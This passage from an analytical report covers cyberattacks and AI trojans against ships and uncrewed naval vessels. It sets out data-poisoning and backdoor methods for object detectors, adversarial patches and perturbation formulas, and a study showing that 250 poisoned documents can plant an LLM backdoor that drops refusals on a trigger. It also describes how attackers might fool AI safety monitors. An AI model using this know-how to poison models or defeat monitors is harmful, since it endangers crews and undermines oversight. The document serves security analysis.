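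War on the Rocks predicts that these failures would degrade a fleet's knowledge of its surroundings faster than its ability to launch missiles, because uncrewed vessels will do much of the scouting. Commanders might then feel pressure to fire before they lose the chance, while knowing less about their targets.

### Malware in industrial controls on land

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, showed that malware can reach the controllers that run physical machinery, even on a network with no direct internet connection. It changed the speed of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while showing operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

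The second attack used malware called Triton, which investigators found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. It targeted the safety controllers, which shut the plant down before a fault becomes dangerous. The intruders set off a shutdown in June, which staff mistook for a mechanical problem. Another shutdown in August led investigators to the malware. Someone had left physical keys on the controllers in a position that allowed changes to their programs. Ships have similar protective devices on engines and generators. Malware can stop the ship by triggering these devices, or disable them so that a machine runs until it breaks.

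Both attacks required detailed knowledge of one plant and its controllers, which suggests that a similar attack on a warship would need long preparation. A more recent attack took much less skill. Overnight on 11–12 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France, most of them supermarkets. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). A French government report counted at least 15 fires. The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges* reports that the company behind many of the units said several were obsolete or had outdated firmware, the built-in software that runs a device.

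France blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran's mission to the United Nations did not respond to requests for comment, and Iran routinely denies such operations.

The attackers in France did more than switch off the cooling equipment. They used its controls to heat supermarket cold rooms at night, when the shops were empty. When hackers hit refrigeration at a major French blood bank in November, employees acted quickly to save the blood, according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). A USV is more like the supermarket, since nobody is aboard to notice the heat. However, a navy should be able to keep its cooling controls much further from the public internet than a shop does.

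### The attack on the VL Prosperity

The closest recent case at sea involved a commercial ship, the VL Prosperity, a 333-metre, Liberian-flagged oil tanker that was sailing from Egypt to Texas in August 2026. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported on 20 August that hackers had attacked it on 7 August in the Strait of Gibraltar. A team from the US Coast Guard and the FBI boarded the tanker on 21 August and stayed for four days.

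The Coast Guard said that "foreign cyber actors" had compromised a tanker's network (Greig, 2026, *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’*). Rear Admiral Amy Grable, who commands the Coast Guard's cyber force, confirmed that investigators had found malicious activity, but said the teams found no evidence that the ship was unsafe to navigate when they boarded it (CBS News, *Coast Guard and FBI boarded 2 energy tankers due to cyberattacks*). US officials have not publicly said who was responsible.

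Mehr went much further. Citing an unnamed crew member, it claimed that the hackers had reduced the flow of cooling water to the engine, raised the engine's speed and interfered with its fuel and lubricating oil. On 5 October Bloomberg reported that investigators had evidence that hackers had accessed the propulsion system (gCaptain, *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker*, 2026). It cited US officials who were not authorised to discuss the matter.

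| Question | US officials on the record | Bloomberg's reporting | Iranian media |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the hackers reach? | The ship's network | The propulsion system, temporarily | Propulsion, navigation and cargo systems |
| What happened to the engine? | No reports of operational disruption | Unclear what the hackers could have controlled | Less cooling, higher speed, interference with fuel and oil |
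| Did the ship lose communications? | Not confirmed | Yes, before the boarding | Yes, for 30 hours |
| Was it safe when boarded? | No evidence that it was unsafe to navigate | No separate finding | No claim about the boarding |

The interference Mehr described could damage an engine, because engines produce more heat at higher speed and need water to cool them. Rob Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, called the published details "spot on". But someone who knew marine engines could invent a realistic account of an attack. Quinton DuBose, a former Coast Guard cyber official, cautioned that nobody had verified the Iranian story and that hackers linked to Iran often exaggerate their influence.

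The official statements don't rule out interference before the boarding. The team arrived two weeks after the date Mehr gave for the attack, so the crew could have restored the engine by then. US officials told CBS News that the tanker slowed near Gibraltar around the time of the attack, but ships slow for many reasons, and the FBI was still reporting no operational disruption in October. The evidence for an intrusion is strong. The evidence that hackers reached the propulsion system is credible but comes from anonymous sources, and no US official has publicly confirmed that the hackers changed how the engine ran.

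The VL Prosperity may not have been the only target. The Coast Guard and FBI boarded the gas carrier Kohaku on 24 August, according to PortNews' *US probes tanker cyberattacks as threat watch widens to nearly 20 ships*. Hackers targeted several other commercial vessels in late August, but there was no indication at the time that they had taken control of any. An intrusion into a ship's computers often does not reach its machinery. CyberScoop's *After ‘significant’ malware attack, U.S. Coast Guard issues maritime security advisory* reported that in 2019 malware badly degraded the computers on a merchant ship bound for New York but did not affect its essential controls.

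The experts disagree about whether such attacks could become "remote hijacking". Grable accepted the phrase as a good description of the risk. Lee also thought it was realistic to worry that an attacker with a foothold could interfere with a ship, or even run it aground. He said that on many ships one firewall separates the satellite connection from a network that may carry navigation, propulsion, ballast and steering. DuBose doubted that somebody could "just take control of the ship", because ships are so complicated. He expected attackers to disrupt one or more systems until the ship became unsafe. CBS News' *Coast Guard, FBI boarded Texas-bound commercial oil tanker to investigate cyberattack* had earlier called remote hijacking unlikely.

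The disagreement is partly about what counts as hijacking. To steer a tanker to a chosen place, an attacker would need to control the rudder and engine together, know the ship's position and keep the crew from taking over. Stopping the engine at a bad moment in a narrow channel takes far less control and could still run the ship aground. DuBose's view seems the better guide to crewed ships. Svante Einarsson of the ship advisory firm DNV told Bloomberg that their sailors can usually fall back on other systems.

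His doubts apply less to a USV. Software already controls its rudder and engines, and there is no crew aboard to take manual control. An intruder who could issue valid commands might steer it without understanding how each machine works. No public evidence shows this happening to a naval USV, and disrupting the cooling or power would still be simpler if the attacker only wanted to stop it.

### The failure of USS Yorktown

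A software failure has stopped a warship at sea without any attack. On 21 September 1997 the US cruiser Yorktown lost control of its propulsion off Cape Charles, Virginia. The Navy was using the ship to test its Smart Ship programme, which used networked computers to reduce the crew's work. GCN (1998) reported that a petty officer calibrating a fuel valve had entered a zero into a database.

The software tried to divide by that zero, and the database overflowed. This crashed all the consoles on the network and the small remote terminals, according to a Navy memo quoted in Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998). The ship was dead in the water for about two hours and 45 minutes. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer for the Navy, said the failure lasted longer and was more complicated than reported. Fleet officials denied that it lasted longer and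 said the ship did not need a tow, according to the same article.

People also disagreed about the cause. Navy officials blamed human error and rejected early suspicion of the Windows NT operating system. Route Fifty's editorial *It's a smart lesson* (1998) blamed bad software design. Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998) reports that CAE, the control system's developer, said a newer version would have prevented the overload. CAE had an interest in defending its product, but its explanation, like the editorial, suggests that the software was at fault. A sailor's typing mistake should not be able to stop a cruiser, and software that checked the number before using it would have kept the mistake harmless.

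The Yorktown failure shows how one bad value can spread through a shared database to working machinery. If malware had entered the zero using the petty officer's login, the software would probably have processed it the same way. The ship's computers were not running modern AI, and their software is now decades old, so the failure is weak evidence of how easily anyone could stop a ship today.

Fleet officials said they had trained the system's administrators to bypass a bad data field, and the captain said his sailors had become better at restoring the system quickly. A USV would have no crew aboard to do this, so it would need software or a remote operator. Even an outage of less than three hours can be too long in a battle. A carrier making 30 knots would travel more than 80 nautical miles while its escort lay stopped, which would amount to a mission kill for the escort.

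### A simulated attack on a battleship

Researchers can't easily crash a real warship as a test, so some build simulations. In *Assuring Safe Navigation and Network Operations of Autonomous Ships*, Rivas, Stevens and colleagues describe one that a team at Johns Hopkins University published in 2024. The simulated battleship had an autopilot that followed waypoints and turned away from obstacles, a weapon that fired according to the target's distance, and a module that calculated the power needed to move the hull. An industrial control network carried data between the parts.

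The team added two AI monitors. One learned to predict the autopilot's heading and speed, and could take over or stop the ship when something looked wrong. The other checked power and weapon data for signs of compromise. The team then simulated three kinds of attack by falsifying the ship's position or speed, the weapon's settings, and the power readings.

The basic autopilot hit an obstacle in nine of ten test voyages without an attack. With the navigation monitor active, the ship avoided a collision in seven of those nine. In ten further scenarios with false positions or speeds, the monitors detected the problem and halted the ship every time. In separate tests on weapon and power data, the security monitor recognised 2,455 of 2,493 compromises, or 98.5 per cent. All 38 misses involved one type of weapon fault, and the monitor missed about 15 per cent of the cases of that type.

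These numbers depend heavily on the simple setting. The researchers acknowledge that the autopilot was prone to failure, so a monitor had plenty of room to improve it. The security monitor learned from simulated attacks and was then tested on more data from the same simulation, but a real intruder could do something the monitor had never seen.

The published drag formula also contains a mistake. It uses the hull's speed, but drag normally rises with the square of that speed. At 10 metres a second, the formula gives a propulsion power of about 1.8 megawatts instead of 18. The mistake may not be in the program, but it is still a reason not to treat the power results as predictions for a real ship.

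The simulation also leaves out much of the machinery the AI depends on. Rivas and colleagues tested false power readings, but they describe no attack that cut power or cooling to the computers running the monitors. Their results therefore apply to monitors that keep working while the rest of the ship is under attack.

Halting the ship in response to an attack was the safe choice in the simulation because it prevented a collision. But a halted ship may be enough for an enemy who only wants a mission kill. An attacker who learned what triggered the monitor could use false data to make it stop the ship, even though the engines, weapons and AI all still worked.

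## Trojans hidden inside the AI model

A model trojan can make a ship's AI fail when an enemy shows it the trigger, even if the ship's engines are sound, its computers are running cool and its networks are free of malware.

Research on trojans in vision models mostly uses street scenes and everyday photographs. *CIS-BA* (2025), a paper on triggers for real-world use, says research on trojans in object detectors, the models that find and label things in an image, is still at an early stage. There is less evidence from the sea, and the main public test is a British one from 2023.

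### How a model learns a hidden rule

A recognition model learns from images in which someone has drawn a box around each object and labeled it. During training, software compares the model's answers with those labels, calculates an error called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the model relies on whichever visual patterns best predict the labels. Training does not check whether the labels are true or the patterns make sense.

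An attacker can hide a Trojan in a model by poisoning its training data. Suppose a navy trains a model on 10,000 images of patrol boats and fishing boats. An attacker picks 100 of the patrol boats, adds an orange square to each hull and changes the label to "fishing boat". A model that ignores the square will get those 100 images wrong, so it can't score above 99 per cent on the training data. A model that treats the square as proof of a fishing boat can score 100 per cent, so training favours it. The square is also easy to learn because it looks much the same every time, while real boats vary in shape, angle and distance.

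In symbols, training looks for parameters that make this total as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ ℓ(f(T(x)), t)

Here f is the model and ℓ is its error on one example. The first sum covers the clean images x with their true labels y. The second covers the poisoned images, where T adds the trigger and t is the attacker's label. A large model can usually make both sums small at once, because it can learn to apply a different rule when the trigger is present.

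Poisoning can damage a model without planting a trojan. An attacker who scrambles labels at random makes the model worse at everything. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, cite a 2017 result in which poisoning 3 per cent of the data reduced accuracy by 11 per cent. Damage on that scale would show up in an ordinary test. An attacker can also make the model bad at recognising one class of object, such as periscopes. A test with enough periscopes would reveal the problem. A trojan is harder to find because the model recognises periscopes well until the trigger appears.

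Some published trojan attacks change only the images and leave the labels correct, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. An attacker who controls the training process can also change what the training rewards. Still, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes data poisoning as the predominant method in this research.

A model can also pick up a false rule without an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence community's agency IARPA, calls these "natural" trojans. The report's example is a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds because its training pictures nearly always showed the two together. A naval model might likewise learn that grey hulls belong near naval bases. An enemy who discovered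 such a shortcut could exploit it without touching the training data, and investigators might struggle to tell afterwards whether anyone had planted it.

### The attacker's two aims

The attacker wants the model to work normally on clean inputs and to fail in a chosen way on triggered ones. Let g be a model trained on clean data and f the trojaned version. The two aims are then:

1. Pr[f(x) = y] ≥ Pr[g(x) = y] − ε
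2. Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t] ≥ 1 − δ

The attacker wants both ε and δ to be small. The first condition keeps the trojaned model nearly as accurate as a clean one, so that the navy accepts it. The probability in the second condition is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's result. It excludes inputs for which the attacker's answer is already correct, such as a real fishing boat labelled "fishing boat". If the attacker wants the model to miss objects, t is "no object".

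For example, a clean model might label 95 per cent of boats correctly and the trojaned version 94.6 per cent. Two untampered training runs could easily differ by that much. If the trojaned model also labels 90 of every 100 marked patrol boats as fishing boats, its attack success rate is 90 per cent.

A Trojan's success rate is specific to the test, because it depends on the size and position of the trigger, the images and the rule for counting a success. A rate of 95 per cent on edited photographs doesn't mean that a flag on a real boat would trigger the Trojan 95 times in 100.

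### Four effects on an object detector

A detector has to report what is in a scene and where, so a trojan can corrupt it in several ways. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four effects and tested them on two detectors, using standard collections of everyday photographs. The attacker could alter some of the training images and labels but had no access to the training process. The table gives the results, with examples of what each effect might mean at sea.

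| Effect | What the trigger does | Possible result at sea | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The model reports an object that isn't there | A USV stops or turns for a phantom boat | 95–98% |
| Single misclassification | An object beside the trigger gets the attacker's label | A warship appears as a fishing boat | 59–88% |
| Scene-wide misclassification | One trigger changes the label of every object in view | A whole formation appears as merchant ships | 47–76% |
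| Disappearance | The model fails to report an object beside the trigger | A USV holds its course towards a vessel | 55–80% |

Chan and colleagues counted an object as detected only if the model gave it a score above 0.5 and the model's box matched the object's position closely enough. The objects that vanished under this rule had an average score below 0.22, so most had not merely slipped from, say, 0.51 to 0.49.

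Making the model detect an object that isn't there was the easiest effect to teach, because the model only has to memorise the trigger. To make an object vanish, the trigger has to cancel out everything else in the image that identifies the object. Chan and colleagues also checked that the trigger wasn't just covering the objects up. When they tested clean detectors on images containing the trigger, fewer than 5 per cent of the objects disappeared.

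The attacker also needs enough examples of the thing to be hidden. When Chan and colleagues tried to hide sheep instead of people, the success rate was only 37 per cent, because the photographs contained far fewer sheep. Images of a class of enemy warship may be scarce too, which would make it harder to hide that class through poisoned data alone.

Later work suggests that some of these rates overstate the danger. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, retested the misclassification attack on three detectors. The attacker's label appeared on more than 99 per cent of the triggered objects, but on between 45 and 76 per cent of them the model also drew a second box with the correct label. On a destroyer, a contact labelled both "warship" and "fishing boat" would probably prompt an officer to look again. On a USV, the outcome would depend on which label the software kept.

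Attacks meant to make objects disappear were also unreliable. Methods that poison only the data hid between 29 and 98 per cent of objects in everyday photographs, depending on the method and the detector. Poisoning more of the images either helped little or damaged the model's normal performance, which defeats the attacker's first aim. The double labels are a real flaw in how earlier researchers counted success, though Dunnett and colleagues had a reason to stress the faults of older attacks because they were promoting a rival one.

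An attacker who controls the training can go further and disable a detector across the whole scene. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) assumes this control and presents two versions of such a trojan. One makes nearly everything vanish from the detector's output, and on one detector it cut a standard accuracy score from 54 to 14 out of 100 when the trigger was present. The other floods the output with false objects and brought the same score below 1.

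The many false objects also slowed the computer, because the software had to sort through them all. On a fast graphics processor, one detector went from 5 milliseconds an image to 114, or from almost 200 images a second to fewer than nine. A trojan can therefore reduce availability as well as integrity, and a crew might at first mistake it for malware using up the processor.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trojan

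A navy would normally accept a recognition model after running it on thousands of scenes and counting its mistakes. That works for faults that appear often, but an attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever appears by accident, so the tests may miss it.

Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one scene per million and the navy tests 10,000 scenes. If the scenes are independent, the chance that the test contains at least one trigger is

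1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

or about 1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger even once, the navy would need about three million scenes. Collecting and labelling that many would be very expensive, and the attacker could respond by choosing something rarer.

Even if the test scenes included the trigger, engineers might not notice the trojan. A model that is 95 per cent accurate makes about 500 mistakes in 10,000 scenes. The trojan would add one more, a patrol boat classified as a fishing boat, and an engineer would have no obvious reason to single it out. Running the scene again would not distinguish it either, because most of the ordinary mistakes would also recur when their scenes were repeated.

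The test also has to be independent of the poisoned data. If the navy takes its test scenes from the same store as its training images, some may carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and the test would then count the trojaned model's wrong answers as correct. A separate set of test images, collected and labelled by different people, avoids this. But the trigger is so rare that it would probably not appear in those images, and the test would still miss the trojan.

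### The Bauza test of 2023

The Royal Navy's Bauza is an experimental uncrewed surface vessel (USV) operated by the University of Plymouth. Its instruments measure sound and water conditions to support anti-submarine work. A person normally controls it from a remote centre, while a model marks objects ahead in the camera images. If the link drops, the AI takes over and stops the craft when it detects an object.

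Walter and colleagues, all at Plymouth, tested whether poisoned training data could defeat that model. Running a corrupted model on a large, heavy craft in a busy port would have been unsafe, so they used Yellow Tin, a much smaller USV, and kept manual control of the throttle in risky trials. They describe Yellow Tin's AI model as identical to Bauza's in one passage but call its software a mock-up in another. Both could be true if the recognition model was the same and the rest of the software was simpler. In that case, the test is better evidence about the model than about Bauza as a whole.

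The poisoned model detected a nearby vessel correctly until the trigger, a multicoloured flag, came into view. The model then put the vessel into a false category that the anti-collision system didn't register, and Yellow Tin ran into it. Misclassifying the vessel as a buoy would not have caused the collision, because the software responded to every object it registered in the same way.

Of the conditions at sea, sunlight affected the trigger most, and the trigger worked more consistently when the light came from behind the USV. The team tried patches from the size of an A4 sheet to a panel of two metres by one, and larger ones worked from farther away. Bright patches worked at greater distances than those in marine camouflage colours, so the most effective triggers were also the easiest for a lookout to notice. Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened the attack, but they also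 made the model worse at recognising vessels, so a dirty lens gives little protection.

Walter and colleagues did not measure the size of these effects and suggested that later work do so. Their account of the poisoning trial gives no attack success rate, number of runs or distances. It shows the poisoned model with and without the flag, but not a clean model facing the same flag, which would have been a useful control. A two-metre panel covers part of a small boat, so it could have caused some of the effect by making the boat harder to see.

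The team also had advantages that an enemy might not have. They could reach the training data, the prototype had no defences against this kind of attack, and its AI relied on a camera, with no radar to check it against. The test shows that altered training data can lead to a collision on the water, but it can't show how often that would happen, and it reveals little about the systems navies use in 2026.

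### Getting a trigger to work at sea

Researchers have since measured physical triggers more carefully, though on land. Zhang and colleagues placed printed patterns and a real basketball in front of a camera at different angles and distances of one to five metres, and recorded 100 frames in each position. A printed chessboard activated the trojan in 93 per cent of frames when viewed nearly head-on, but in only 15 to 17 per cent when viewed from the sides. At the far end of the range, none of the four printed patterns activated the trojan in any frame.

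The basketball worked much more often after the researchers trained the model on varied pictures of basketballs instead of one fixed pattern. It worked in 58 to 92 per cent of frames across the angles and in about 40 per cent at the greatest distance, five metres, which is still very close for two vessels.

Dunnett and colleagues found a similar gap between edited images and real objects. They trained detectors on pictures of traffic signs with a blue square added digitally, then tested them on photographs of real signs carrying the square. With an older method that poisons only the data, the disappearance rate on one detector fell from 62 per cent on the edited images to 15 per cent on the real signs. Putting the square in random places on the edited images cut the 62 per cent rate to 33 per cent. With their own method, which requires control of the training, the rate fell from 93–98 per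 cent on the edited images to 60–85 per cent on the real signs across four detectors.

*DETOUR* (2026), another paper on detectors, judges whether a trigger is practical by whether it works from several viewpoints and at any position in the image. A trigger at sea would have to do both, because boats roll and turn, waves hide parts of them, and an attacker can't choose where in the frame the marking will appear.

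Distance may be the biggest obstacle to a visual trigger. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces images 1,920 pixels wide, a flat object w metres wide and d metres away spans roughly 1,660 × w/d pixels. A two-metre marking is about 33 pixels wide at 100 metres but only three at a kilometre. Dunnett and colleagues discarded triggers smaller than four pixels, and this marking would be that small beyond about 830 metres. Two vessels closing at 30 knots cover that distance in 54 seconds. A zoom lens would make the marking readable from farther away.

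The boat is much larger than its marking. At a kilometre, a 20-metre boat seen from the side spans about 33 pixels, so the detector may recognise it before the trigger becomes readable. The ship's software could already be tracking the boat by then, and a well-designed tracker doesn't drop a nearby vessel as soon as one camera loses it. Radar would also keep detecting it.

A trojan that hides a vessel from the detector has to keep working from frame to frame. Suppose the software raises an alarm if the detector finds the vessel in any of ten frames. If the trojan succeeds in 60 per cent of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it hides the vessel in all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. At 95 per cent a frame, the chance is about 60 per cent. Consecutive frames look alike, so they aren't independent, and a trigger that works once will often work again. Even so, a success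 rate that looks alarming in a paper may not be enough to hide a vessel for long.

A trojan that creates false contacts doesn't need to work for as long as one that hides real ones. One phantom boat at the right moment might make a USV stop, and Chan and colleagues found that phantoms were the easiest effect to train into a model. An attacker who only wants a mission kill might therefore prefer this kind of trojan.

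Everyday objects work as triggers from more angles than printed patterns, but are more likely to turn up by accident. A trigger that occurs in one scene per thousand would appear about ten times in a test of 10,000 scenes, and might cause unexplained failures on patrol before the attacker was ready. An unusual marking avoids this, but someone has to bring it within view of the ship. Using the trojan also risks losing it, since investigators could study the recorded images and the navy could withdraw the model from every vessel that runs it.

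### Poisoned language models

Navies could also use large language models, which generate text, to summarise intelligence reports, search manuals or suggest options to a commander. The trigger for a trojan in such a model might be a phrase in a report given to the model, so distance, glare and salt would not affect it.

Developers train these models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents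 into the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The trojan failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the text used to train a 13-billion-parameter model. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

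Smaller experiments had similar results. The team taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. They also poisoned the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The resulting models refused such requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

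A possible explanation is that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned text before it learns the rule, as Souly and colleagues hypothesize, and that clean text does little to undo those updates. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean data.

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one would need more documents. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the figure of 250 documents may not hold for much larger models. They did not test whether a trojan planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trojan.

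The result also shouldn't be applied to a ship's cameras, because it concerns text. Chan and colleagues, who worked with images, poisoned between 10 and 30 per cent of them to get the success rates in the table. No one has shown that 250 altered photographs would be enough to corrupt a naval recognition model.

Fluent bad advice would be more dangerous than gibberish, because a commander would notice gibberish at once and stop using the aid. A trojaned aid might leave one submarine sighting out of its summary whenever a certain phrase appeared, and an officer who read only the summary would not know anything was missing. Souly and colleagues did not test anything so subtle. Their closest experiment was the one in which models dropped their refusals, because the output was coherent and the change depended on the trigger.

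Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved security problem because a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and there are too many possible texts to search them all. They call this a "security crisis", which is strong language for a threat with no publicly known naval victim. Their technical point is sound, though. A navy can photograph a recognition model's likely surroundings, but it can't list every message a language model might read.

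### Early access and retraining

All these attacks require access before the model is finished. To alter a navy's training images, an attacker has to reach the people or companies that collect, store or label them, perhaps years before the ship meets an enemy. At that point the attacker may not know which camera the ship will carry, which labels the model will use or whether the navy will keep the altered images. Bauza's developers collected their own images and did not use outside workers to label them. Walter and colleagues judged that this made poisoning less likely, though not impossible.

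Text from the public web is easier for an attacker to reach. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text on Wikipedia. Many developers also start from a model someone else has trained. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the public data and outside models it depends on. The more powerful attacks that Dunnett, Zhang and their colleagues describe assume the attacker controls the training process. An attacker might gain that control by corrupting a supplier or publishing a trojaned model for others to build on.

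Retraining is the attacker's next obstacle, and it weakens some trojans far more than others. Chan and colleagues took detectors trained on poisoned images and trained them further on clean ones. The success rate of attacks that misclassify a single object fell from about 60 per cent to 18, and that of scene-wide misclassification fell from about 48 per cent to 14. The rate for attacks that create phantom objects hardly changed, going from about 95 per cent to 93. The rate for attacks that make objects disappear fell from 80 to 63 per cent on one detector and from 57 to 51 on the other.

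The difference seems to depend on what the model has to retain through retraining. A phantom needs only the trigger, which the clean images don't contain, so retraining on them doesn't contradict the rule that links the trigger to the phantom. Changing an object's label depends on both the trigger and the object's own features, and the way the model represents those features can shift during retraining. After retraining, the trigger still changed the label of 38 per cent of cars but only 5 per cent of televisions, because the two collections used the label "tv" for different sets of things.

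A small amount of retraining may do little to remove a trojan. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their own trojaned detectors on 2 to 4 per cent of the clean training images, and in most cases the disappearance rate stayed above 40 per cent. A navy could instead discard the old parameters and train a new model on data it trusts. That would remove a trojan that existed only in the old parameters, but it costs more and fails if the new data include the same poisoned images.

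The attacker usually can't check whether the trojan has survived. Testing the trigger on the finished model would require a copy of it, and testing it on a ship could give the plan away. Each stage also reduces the odds. Suppose, using invented figures, that the poisoned data reaching the final training set, the trojan surviving retraining, and the trigger being readable when the ships meet each have a 50 per cent chance. Even with an attack success rate of 90 per cent, the attack would work about 11 per cent of the time. A state that can prepare for years and try several suppliers might accept those odds, but it would be unwise to rely on the attack to stop a particular ship on a particular day.

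## Misleading the AI through its sensors

An enemy who can't reach the training data or the ship's computers can still feed the AI false evidence through its cameras, radar or radio. The model then works as its developers intended but gives the wrong answer.

| Method | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | Main difficulty at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | The numbers that make up a camera image | Access to the feed between the camera and the model | The image changes many times a second |
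| Adversarial patch | A printed or painted pattern in the camera's view | A copy of the model, or a similar one to practise on | Distance, angle and glare |
| Physical disguise | A vessel's colour, shape or fittings | A suitable boat | The boat's movement may not fit its appearance |
| False radio signals | The position or identity data that the ship receives | A transmitter within range | Other sensors may disagree |

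### Small changes to an image

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small changes to an image's pixels that an attacker calculates to alter the model's answer. In one common method, the altered image is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓs(x))

Here s(x) is the model's score for the real object, ∇ₓs(x) is how the score changes with each pixel value, and ε is the size of the change. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million values. If changing each value lowers the score by a ten-millionth and the effects add up, the score falls by about 0.6, although a person might see no difference.

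Walter and colleagues, whose poisoning trial used Bauza's recognition model, also tried this on a stored image of a boat. The model's score for the boat fell from 0.82 to below 0.3, the level at which the anti-collision software registers an object. Changing only one pixel or 50 was much less effective.

Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report for RAND, an American research organisation, tested this on a model that labelled 73 per cent of small everyday images correctly. An attacker with an exact copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker who had to guess the design and gather separate training images still cut accuracy to 18 per cent. However, the images may have been so uniform that a substitute model was easy to build.

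These attacks worked on fixed images that the researchers could edit directly. A moving vessel's camera is much harder to attack because the boat, the waves and the light shift from one frame to the next. At Bauza's 60 frames a second, the attacker has about 17 milliseconds to calculate each new perturbation. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) used a search that tried 50 candidates a round for 50 to 500 rounds. Even at 5 milliseconds a try, each image would take about 12 seconds to two minutes. An attacker who had the model's parameters could work faster, but would have to steal them first.

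The attacker also has to insert the altered frames between the camera and the model. Walter and colleagues point out that anyone with that much access could probably take control of the craft by simpler means. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds that, given access, cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks. Pixel perturbations are therefore mainly a danger once malware is aboard. An intruder might still use them to mislead the ship for a long time without revealing the intrusion.

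### Printed patches

With an adversarial patch, the attacker puts the pattern in the scene and the ship's own camera delivers it to the model. The pattern has to work from many viewpoints, so the attacker looks for a patch P that makes this average as small as possible:

E[s(A(P, x, l, t))]

A applies a change t, such as rotation or scaling, to the patch and then adds it to image x at location l. The average covers many images, locations and changes.

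Walter and colleagues considered adversarial patches one of the most likely attacks on Bauza, because a patch made for one model often works on another. They hid a boat from the model with a patch on its wheelhouse, but they added the patch to the image digitally. Rain and waves had already lowered the model's score for the boat to 0.57, so the boat was easier to hide.

In the RAND study, Zhang and colleagues attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the three detectors. Digital versions of the patches had cut detection almost to zero. The printed ones could confuse the detectors at around 100 feet, for instance by making one Jeep look like two objects, but above that height the camera could no longer make out the pattern. The team estimated that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft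 might take a patch the size of a football field.

They also calculated that, in video at 30 frames a second, the detector would still find a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average even if the patch had a 99 per cent success rate. That could be often enough for software to track the vehicle. Like the earlier ten-frame example, the calculation treats frames as independent, so the real gaps between detections could be longer.

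RAND's conclusion that such attacks are less dangerous than academic papers imply seems sound for surveillance from the air. It is less certain for ships, whose cameras may see a small boat from the side at a few hundred metres. None of the three detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often classified the Jeep as a building, so the test was also a poor guide to how a model built for its task would perform. The study left out attempts to make a detector report objects that aren't there, which may be enough to stop a USV.

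In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) of Duke University studied a shore camera that protects a port against hostile USVs. He trained three detectors on 25,262 images of vessels, 261 of which showed USVs. Without patches, the detectors found 91 to 96 per cent of the USVs in the test images. He then digitally added patches in printable colours to the lower hull and simulated conditions such as glare, spray and rough water.

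| What the attacker knew about the detector | Share of craft the patch hid |
|---|---|
| Everything, including its parameters | 18–23% |
| Its model family, but not its size | 18–29% |
| Nothing, because the patch came from another kind of model | 5–8% |

Each rate comes from only 33 to 37 images. The 18 per cent for an attacker with full knowledge is six craft out of 33, which is consistent with a true rate of about 9 to 34 per cent. The small differences between the first two rows therefore mean little. Severe glare or spray raised the rate by up to 22 percentage points.

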